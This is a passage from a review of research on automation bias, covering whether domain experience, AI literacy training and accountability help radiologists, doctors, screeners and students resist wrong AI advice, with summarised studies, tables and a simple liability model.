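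Professional experience did not protect the radiologists much. They were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their accuracy did not differ significantly with how often or how recently they had read mammograms, or with their experience of AI tools. However, more than half the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the sample may have included too few specialists to show an advantage.

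The researchers did not record the radiologists' answers before they clicked the button, so we cannot tell whether the radiologists had formed only a vague impression by then or a clear one that the suggestion displaced. The timing shows at most that an opportunity for independent judgement is not enough to prevent automation bias.

### Whether the experienced judgement is better

The radiologists' readings without AI in Kim and colleagues' study support the second premise. The inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms, while the moderately and very experienced ones found 97% and 94%. The very experienced ones also raised the fewest false alarms.

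The advantage is smaller in other work. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays for a living, and 54 students looked for injuries on X-rays of the arm and hand. Before seeing any AI output, the qualified group was right 57% of the time and the students 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many participants viewed the images on phones, which may have reduced the benefit of expertise.

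Reviewers with more experience also tend to be more accurate when they use AI, although this can simply reflect their own skill. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians using AI performed worse than senior ones, but the difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for the type of scan.

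Unaided skill may also decline once a tool is in routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. Something else that changed over the same period may explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, years of practice after a tool arrives may protect less against automation bias than years of practice before.

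### Noticing that the AI is wrong

Some of the best evidence on the third premise comes from a fault in a statistical tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them the tool, which displayed a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases. It later emerged that the tool had been reading some of its inputs wrongly, often as zeros, and had displayed wrong scores.

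De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the workers had ordered investigations in nearly 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Later outcomes also supported their decisions. After an investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

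The workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They clearly resisted them only in the highest range, where screening out a case could require a supervisor's approval. They ordered investigations in 66% of all cases flagged for mandatory investigation, compared with 57% of the cases the tool had flagged by mistake.

The workers responded to the tool. Among cases whose recalculated score would have triggered the mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

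These results show that the workers' decisions followed the facts of the case better than the displayed scores did, but not that anyone noticed a conflict. A worker who decided mainly from the phone call and the family's records, and gave the score only modest weight, would have produced the same pattern without suspecting that a score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not detected it from the scores alone.

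A reviewer with good independent evidence may therefore resist a tool's error without noticing it. The call workers could look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts probably mattered. The researchers could not compare experienced workers with newer ones, so it remains unknown whether someone trained with the score on screen would have resisted its errors equally well.

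The study of trainee radiologists came closer to measuring whether participants noticed wrong advice, because it asked them to rate their confidence in each risk estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced trainees gave correct estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a 1, while early-stage trainees gave them a 4 and a 3. The advanced trainees evidently recognised most of the wrong estimates, and the early-stage trainees had some doubts but often followed the advice anyway.

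But these errors were large, with the wrong estimates differing from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Six of the eight wrong suggestions that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used were only one BI-RADS category away from the right answer. This might help explain why experience made no significant difference in that study, because a small error can look like an everyday disagreement between competent radiologists.

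### Keeping one's own answer

A reviewer who notices a conflict with the AI still has to decide whether to trust it or their own judgment. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable for them to defer to the AI, although doing so led them to wrong answers. More experienced radiologists had more confidence in their own ratings.

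Qualified radiographers also reported changing their minds less often than students after seeing the AI's diagnosis (19% of the time, compared with 33%).

Rosbach and colleagues measured the link between automation bias and years of practice more directly. They asked 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Participants repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

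In 38 of the 560 readings with AI (7%), a participant changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, right advice led to a correction.

Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. Someone with more than 15 years in the field would therefore score about 0.18 lower than someone with less than five years and the same levels of confidence. A ten-second time limit raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, about as much as one step down in experience. However, only two participants had less than five years' experience, while 15 participants had more than 15 years.

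The measure of reliance also ignores whether a pathologist moved toward the advice or away from it. It divides the change between the two estimates by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI's advice is 50%, and the second estimate is 20%. The pathologist has moved away from the advice but gets a reliance score of 0.25. If experienced pathologists are more consistent from one reading to the next, they will score lower than less experienced ones even if the AI affects everyone equally.

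Ordinary inconsistency could also account for some of the 38 negative consultations. No group estimated the images twice without AI, so it is unclear how often people cross the 25% line by chance.

Experienced reviewers may also keep their own answer in an experiment but not at work. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. For them, the fourth premise could fail even if the first three held.

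### Evidence against a protective effect

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found no reliable link between experience and the benefit of AI. They analysed 15 diagnostic questions using data from the same chest X-ray experiment as Agarwal and colleagues. Their sample of 140 radiologists was much larger than those in the studies that found a clear gradient with experience.

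AI improved some radiologists' answers and made others' worse. But radiologists with more than six years' experience did not benefit significantly more or less than the rest. Neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI tools before predicted the benefit, and the three characteristics together did not predict it either.

Wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate. Their average error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth on a 100-point scale, but rose by 16.8 points when the AI was off by more than 80 points. AI errors that large were rare.

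Yu and colleagues also explain how regression to the mean can lead a study to wrongly conclude that weaker reviewers gain the most from AI. A radiologist who does badly on an X-ray through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI, and one who does well through good luck will probably do worse. If researchers use the same X-rays to measure both unaided skill and improvement, the radiologists who look weakest will therefore seem to improve most.

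When the researchers deliberately made the mistake of measuring unaided performance and benefit from AI on the same X-rays, they found a strong link between poor performance and benefit. The link was no longer statistically significant when they measured performance on one set of X-rays and benefit on another. Martin's analysis of all 227 radiologists found that less accurate radiologists gained more from AI, but it used a different measure of accuracy.

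Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it. A hospital could therefore expect its best radiologists to remain its best, but could not use years of service to identify which ones AI helps or harms. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with the tool on a realistic set of cases.

Similarly, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2020 that faulty AI advice on images of skin lesions misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

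### Following less advice or judging it better

Many of these results have two possible explanations. Experienced reviewers may be better at distinguishing good advice from bad, or they may just give all advice less weight. A reviewer who follows less advice avoids some of the AI's errors but also misses some of its corrections.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between caution and discernment. A reviewer has 1,000 files, and the AI could mislead them on 80 and correct them on 150. Two colleagues have the same unaided judgement. The cautious one follows the AI half as often as the first reviewer, whether its advice is good or bad. The discerning one resists more of the bad advice and accepts more of the good.

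| Reviewer | Wrong advice followed (of 80 files) | Right advice followed (of 150 files) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 40 | 60 | 150 |
| Cautious colleague | 20 | 30 | 160 |
| Discerning colleague | 20 | 90 | 100 |

The totals include the 20 files that both the reviewer and the AI get wrong. In an experiment that tested only wrong advice, the two colleagues would appear equally well protected, because each would make half as many harmful switches as the original reviewer. Yet the cautious colleague makes more errors overall than the original reviewer. The national security professionals who gave little weight to advice from any source behaved more like the cautious colleague.

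The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used both right and wrong advice, but its results still cannot separate the two explanations. Suppose each radiologist adopts the AI's category, right or wrong, on a fixed share of mammograms and judges the rest alone. Accuracy will then be higher with right advice than with wrong advice by an amount equal to that share.

| Radiologists | Share of suggestions adopted blindly | Accuracy on the rest |
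|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% |

These figures reproduce the experiment's results even though the calculation assumes that nobody can tell good advice from bad. When the advice is wrong, the very experienced radiologists do better because they know more and follow less of it. When the advice is right, their greater knowledge makes up for the corrections they reject, so every group scores about 80%. Such a fit is always easy to find with two unknowns for each pair of results. The radiologists may therefore have been able to tell good advice from bad, but the experiment could not have detected it.

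A study can separate the explanations only if it records what people would decide without AI, gives them both right and wrong advice, and reports the results by level of experience.

| Study | Unaided judgement on the same cases? | Right and wrong advice compared by experience? | Able to separate the explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
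| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | No | No | No |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Yu and colleagues | For 33 of 140 radiologists | No | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes | No | Not for experience |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In principle |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakly |

Yu and colleagues' result is consistent with experienced radiologists following less of the AI's advice. They measured the net benefit of AI, and a radiologist who follows less advice can get the same net benefit as one who follows more, because avoiding some of the AI's errors can offset losing some of its corrections.

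Rosbach and colleagues found that their participants as a group gave more weight to good advice. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates that gap. A participant whose first estimate was unusually bad would tend to move closer to the truth on a second reading, and so closer to a good AI estimate, even without seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers did not report whether the gap was larger for experienced participants.

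Kim and colleagues used a suitable design, but their experienced radiologists made almost no errors for the AI to correct. Working alone, the very experienced radiologists had 36 chances between them to find an aneurysm and missed only about two. The inexperienced radiologists missed about 11 when working alone. With AI, they missed none but raised more false alarms, as one would expect from people who accept most of what the AI marks.

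Of the eight studies, only the radiography study provides some evidence of better discrimination. It tested a real neural network that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The table shows how accuracy changed after participants saw both the AI's heatmap and its diagnosis.

| Group | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
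| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

Right advice improved the qualified radiographers' accuracy slightly more than the students', even though the qualified radiographers had fewer wrong answers to correct. Their gain was about 30% of the possible improvement, compared with about 23% for the students. Wrong advice reduced the qualified radiographers' accuracy by about 6% of its initial level, compared with 16% for the students. This suggests that the qualified radiographers did not merely follow less advice, because they should then have gained less than the students from right advice.

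These are net changes in small samples, and the researchers did not test whether the two groups responded differently. Each participant saw only three examinations. The qualified group's accuracy after a wrong AI diagnosis is based on 39 decisions, so a few different answers could have removed its apparent advantage.

If experience mainly makes people follow less advice, whether it helps depends on the tool. Following half as much advice reduces errors only when a reviewer makes more harmful switches than corrections. The hypothetical reviewer makes 40 harmful switches and 60 corrections, so following less advice would increase errors. The pathology staff made 38 harmful switches and 29 corrections around the 25% cutoff, so more caution would have helped them there. But the AI also brought their estimates closer to the true percentages on average, so more caution could have made those estimates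 less accurate.

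## Whether training and experience with AI tools protect

If professional experience only partly protects reviewers against AI errors, experience with AI might add protection. "AI experience" can mean long use of one tool, general knowledge of AI, or training in how a tool fails, and a reviewer can have any of these without the others.

A radiologist who has used the same detector for five years has a sense of how often it is right, but that sense is distorted if nobody reports the detector's misses. A course on how language models work teaches reviewers why the models make mistakes, but doesn't show them which of today's cases a model got wrong. In the spacecraft simulations, practising on cases where a tool fails changed how people checked it, though mainly for the kind of failure they had practised with.

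Two of the radiology experiments found that previous experience with AI tools made no significant difference, but neither followed radiologists as they got used to a tool.

### Where attention goes

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey give a reason to expect that long use of a tool does little to prevent overreliance. People have limited attention, so when a system handles one of their tasks reliably, they shift attention to the tasks they still do by hand. This usually does no harm because the system is right, so they have no reason to shift it back. When the system eventually fails, their attention is on other tasks, a pattern researchers call complacency.

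Parasuraman and Manzey explain automation bias in a similar way. After receiving a recommendation, a person pays less attention to evidence that could contradict it, and may even look at that evidence without taking it in.

On this theory, experts are vulnerable because they too have to divide their attention. Practice with a reliable system adds to the successes that drew their attention away from it. A reviewer told to check everything has to divide attention between checking and other work on every case, and nearly every check finds nothing wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

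Training seems able to reduce overreliance, but there is little sign that it can remove it. Skitka's lesson on automation errors reduced how many wrong instructions students followed, and people in Manzey's own experiments checked more thoroughly after seeing an aid fail. The conclusion about training is therefore too strong if it means that training has no effect.

Researchers later found automation bias in people with only one task, so competition between separate tasks cannot fully explain it. Attention may still matter within a single case, since a radiologist looking at one part of a scan is not looking at the rest. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when software was marking polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They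 may have been leaving the search to the software, or just searching more efficiently.

Long use could also be riskier when a tool is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that Lyell and Coiera's review found people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has spent years with a very good tool is in the first situation.

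### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

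Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 language model, as well as their usual references. Half the doctors received the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

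| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered the reasoning score on those cases by about 28 points.

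However, only part of that loss is overreliance, because the error-free advice probably corrected some mistakes that the doctors who received it would have made alone. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

The trial also included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more. Wrong advice still lowered the trained doctors' scores substantially, even though their 20 hours of training included practice in critical evaluation and they were free to ignore the advice.

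*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same team's test of a remedy that gives doctors information about the particular case. The 72 doctors, again trained in AI, judged six cases with optional advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green-to-red traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

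Doctors who saw the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A warning about a particular case shows a doctor where to focus, which a general course cannot do. But the doctors received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot show that the traffic light caused the improvement.

The doctors may also have relied on the traffic light as a second AI. That helps when the other models can detect the error. Those models may be good at detecting errors that researchers have planted in ChatGPT's answers, but worse at detecting natural errors that all language models tend to make.

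### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets receive instruction in AI and military decision-making, but they are not experienced professionals. Their average age was about 23, and they had not yet become officers.

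Every participant decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, saw advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it right or wrong at random. Some rounds had no advice.

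The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Outcome | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but rejected correct advice about as often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept correct advice, and that the two problems may need separate remedies.

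The figures for correct advice are hard to interpret, though, because they seem to count a cadet who was right from the start and then saw the AI agree as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, but random advice on a yes-or-no question contradicts the first answer only about half the time. The design gave the 236 cadets AI advice in about 524 of their 1,180 easier rounds, so the 516 rounds in the table must include nearly all the rounds with advice, including those where the AI agreed.

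If so, the 44.4% and 45.1% are not rates of under-reliance, and their similarity does not show that the groups were equally averse to AI. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%, so the cadets probably had fewer mistakes for good advice to correct.

The public's 52% is also barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their first answer, so part of the public's greater willingness to follow wrong advice may have been sensible. However, practice scores did not significantly predict whether people followed wrong advice.

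In rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets were still less likely than the public to follow its advice after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. The estimated chance of following the advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

General knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap. The cadets scored 0.41 on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience that runs from 0 to 1, and the public scored 0.25. But a person's score did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The index is crude, since its knowledge component consists of two quiz questions. The analysis also tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve. Horowitz and Kahn had found such a curve in an earlier study of 9,000 people, from which the public group came. In that study, people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation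 bias.

The cadets' military training may have helped, or they may have cared more about identifying aircraft. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time does not matter, because the task needs no knowledge of technology, but they accept that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

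The cadets seem to have paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly a tool had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Paying attention to testing would help in a real job if the tested tool were better, but it could not help here because the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

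### What short lessons teach

Brief lessons in AI literacy are much cheaper than a military education. The experiments on these lessons mostly involve school students, so the results can suggest how the lessons work but not how well they would work for auditors or radiologists.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All the students then answered eight mathematics puzzles with real recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, half of which were wrong.

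| Response to ChatGPT | Students who read the full text | Students who read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference for wrong recommendations was not statistically significant, and with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The increase in rejected correct recommendations was significant (p = 0.025). The text seems to have made students more cautious without making them better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

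Many of the students probably could not tell when ChatGPT's recommendation was wrong. When they rejected a wrong recommendation, they chose the right answer from the remaining options only 32% of the time. Puppart and Aru did not ask students for their own answers before showing them ChatGPT's, so their figure for wrong recommendations includes students who would have been wrong anyway.

Warning people about AI does little good if they cannot check its answers. Based on that 32%, the full text led students to accept fewer wrong recommendations, which gained them about 0.1 of a right answer over the eight puzzles, but also to reject more correct ones, which lost them about 0.7.

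Encouraging people to be generally suspicious had a similar result in another experiment. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that its researchers Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

A longer and more practical lesson had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models fail and gave students some practice in spotting failures by having them predict whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judge the answer and ask again.

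Two days later, all the students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other students. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher marks. They accepted good prompts about as often as the other students did, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

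The design was weaker than Puppart and Aru's, because timetables determined which whole classes attended the workshop. Another 27 students attended it but missed the test, which would exaggerate the benefit if they were less committed than the students who took it. The researchers also tested the students too soon to know whether the habits lasted.

The two studies differ in age group, task and length of lesson, so they do not establish that practice works and reading does not. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and under-reliance on AI. They also cite a 2021 study in which clinicians with no knowledge of machine learning were seven times as likely as those who knew it very well to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. But that study compared clinicians who already differed in their knowledge rather than training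 them, and agreeing with an AI is not a mistake when the AI is right.

People who know about AI may also overestimate how well they use it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people using ChatGPT overestimated their own performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it most. Similarly, the Greek teachers most confident with technology deferred more to harsh AI marks. Puppart and Aru's students said the full text had taught them how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but it had not clearly helped them reject its errors. Staff asked whether AI training was useful may therefore praise it even if it has not improved their decisions.

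### Whether long use weakens unaided skill

Long use of an AI tool could also undo some of the protection of domain experience. Reviewers resist wrong recommendations partly by relying on their own better judgement, which may get worse if the tool does much of the reviewing for them.

The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can draw a box around a possible polyp on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without the software after using it for other patients. They followed 19 doctors experienced in colonoscopy at Polish clinics that had introduced AI, and compared 795 unaided examinations from before the introduction with 648 from afterwards.

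The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reported that the odds of finding one were 31% lower after adjustment for differences between the patients. Detection fell at every clinic, which a common cause would explain, but the size of the drop varied widely, which suggests that local conditions mattered too.

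Because the study was observational, a heavier workload could also explain the fall in adenoma detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced (Science Media Centre España, 2025). Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas whether or not they use AI.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They could have got used to waiting for a box to appear and searched less thoroughly when the software was off. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the narrower eye movements seen with the software could explain the result. That habit might disappear soon after doctors stop using the software, whereas a lost skill would take time to rebuild.

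Their own trial in Norway tested how well doctors find polyps after losing access to GI Genius, a commercial AI polyp detector. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before using the AI, with it, and after the researchers had removed it. The experienced doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the inexperienced ones between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

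| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterward (95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher), without adjusting for differences between the patients. A lasting loss as large as the 31% in the Polish study would fall outside that range.

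Both results can still be right, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, so the effect may be real but temporary. A temporary effect would still be a problem for a hospital that uses AI for most patients but has to examine some without it. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in detecting them.

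Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors made little use of the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and people who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that aversion to the algorithm may have contributed. Some endoscopists disliked the software's sound signal, and others may have found its false alarms tiring.

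The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. On average, they did their first-phase examinations about seven months after their first examination in the trial, and their last-phase examinations about two years after it. Ordinary practice should have improved their detection over that time, and could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after the AI was removed, so their individual results are weak evidence.

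Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while weaker ones stayed about the same. But ordinary learning over the three years could again have offset a loss of skill.

People who learn the job with AI from the start may never develop the unaided skill, though the little evidence available is more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. With only six doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain this result.

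These colonoscopy studies are evidence about the skill a doctor needs to notice a polyp the software has missed. None of them measured how doctors responded when the AI was wrong, and a doctor can keep that skill without using it while the software is running.

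## Accountability and liability for following or overriding AI

A reviewer who can catch an AI's error may still let it stand because disagreeing feels risky. The professional who signs a decision is usually held responsible for it. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, traditional legal doctrine holds the clinician liable, though AI complicates this because software now contributes to the decision.

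Reviewers risk blame both for following an AI and for overriding it. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expected to be at fault if they trusted a machine and the patient died. Physicians in the same study feared the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could later find one that the radiologist dismissed.

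### How blame can outweigh accuracy

A simple model shows how blame could change a decision. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, so one of them must be right. The reviewer thinks the AI is right with probability *q*. Wrongly following it brings blame *F*, and wrongly overriding it brings blame *O*. An override also costs some effort, *E*, if the reviewer has to explain it. A reviewer who cared only about these costs would override when

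*q* < (*F* − *E*) / (*F* + *O*)

The costs in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | *F* | *O* | *E* | Reviewer overrides if the AI's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, nothing to explain | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Only overrides need explaining | 10 | 10 | 2 | 40% |
| Following the AI also reduces blame | 5 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Trusting a machine looks worse than trusting oneself | 10 | 5 | 0 | 67% |

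When the blame for a mistake is the same either way and the reviewer has nothing to explain, the reviewer chooses whichever answer seems more likely to be right. In the third row, the reviewer accepts an answer that has only a 30% chance of being right. Training in how AI fails would not prevent this, because the reviewer already suspects a mistake.

The model therefore predicts that reviewers will defer to the AI when they have to explain overrides but not agreement. When they alone answer for the result, following the AI no longer protects them, but this only brings the threshold back to 50%. The model predicts that they will resist the AI, rejecting advice they believe is probably right, only if we also assume that others would blame them more for trusting a machine than for trusting themselves. Real reviewers also want to get the answer right, which should keep the threshold closer to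 50% in every row.

### Accountability for accuracy or for speed

Whether accountability reduces automation errors seems to depend on what people have to account for. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told students they would have to justify a particular aspect of their performance on a simulated flight task. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response times or for a separate tracking task did not reduce these errors.

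This is probably because people who must defend a decision's accuracy benefit from checking the instruments, while those who must defend its speed benefit from accepting the computer's answer. If so, a hospital that judges radiologists mainly by how many scans they read may encourage them to accept the AI's errors.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. But Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

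Two other experiments had conflicting results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. In a hiring experiment in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, however, emphasising that participants were responsible for the final decision did not help. They chose suitable candidates more often when they were told about the AI's error rates and biases. Reminding people of their responsibility may make them more careful, but it gives them no information about where the AI is likely to be wrong.

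The experiments that found a benefit from accountability suggest that it can reduce overreliance. They don't show that it causes resistance, which would mean rejecting good advice.

### How potential jurors judge a doctor

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether lay people blame doctors more for following AI advice or for rejecting it. The study recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from a fictional AI system. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

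Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US lay people, 1,358 German lay people and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas US juries consist of lay people.

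| Treatment given | AI's advice | US lay people, 2020 | US lay people, 2023 | German lay people | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose | Agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

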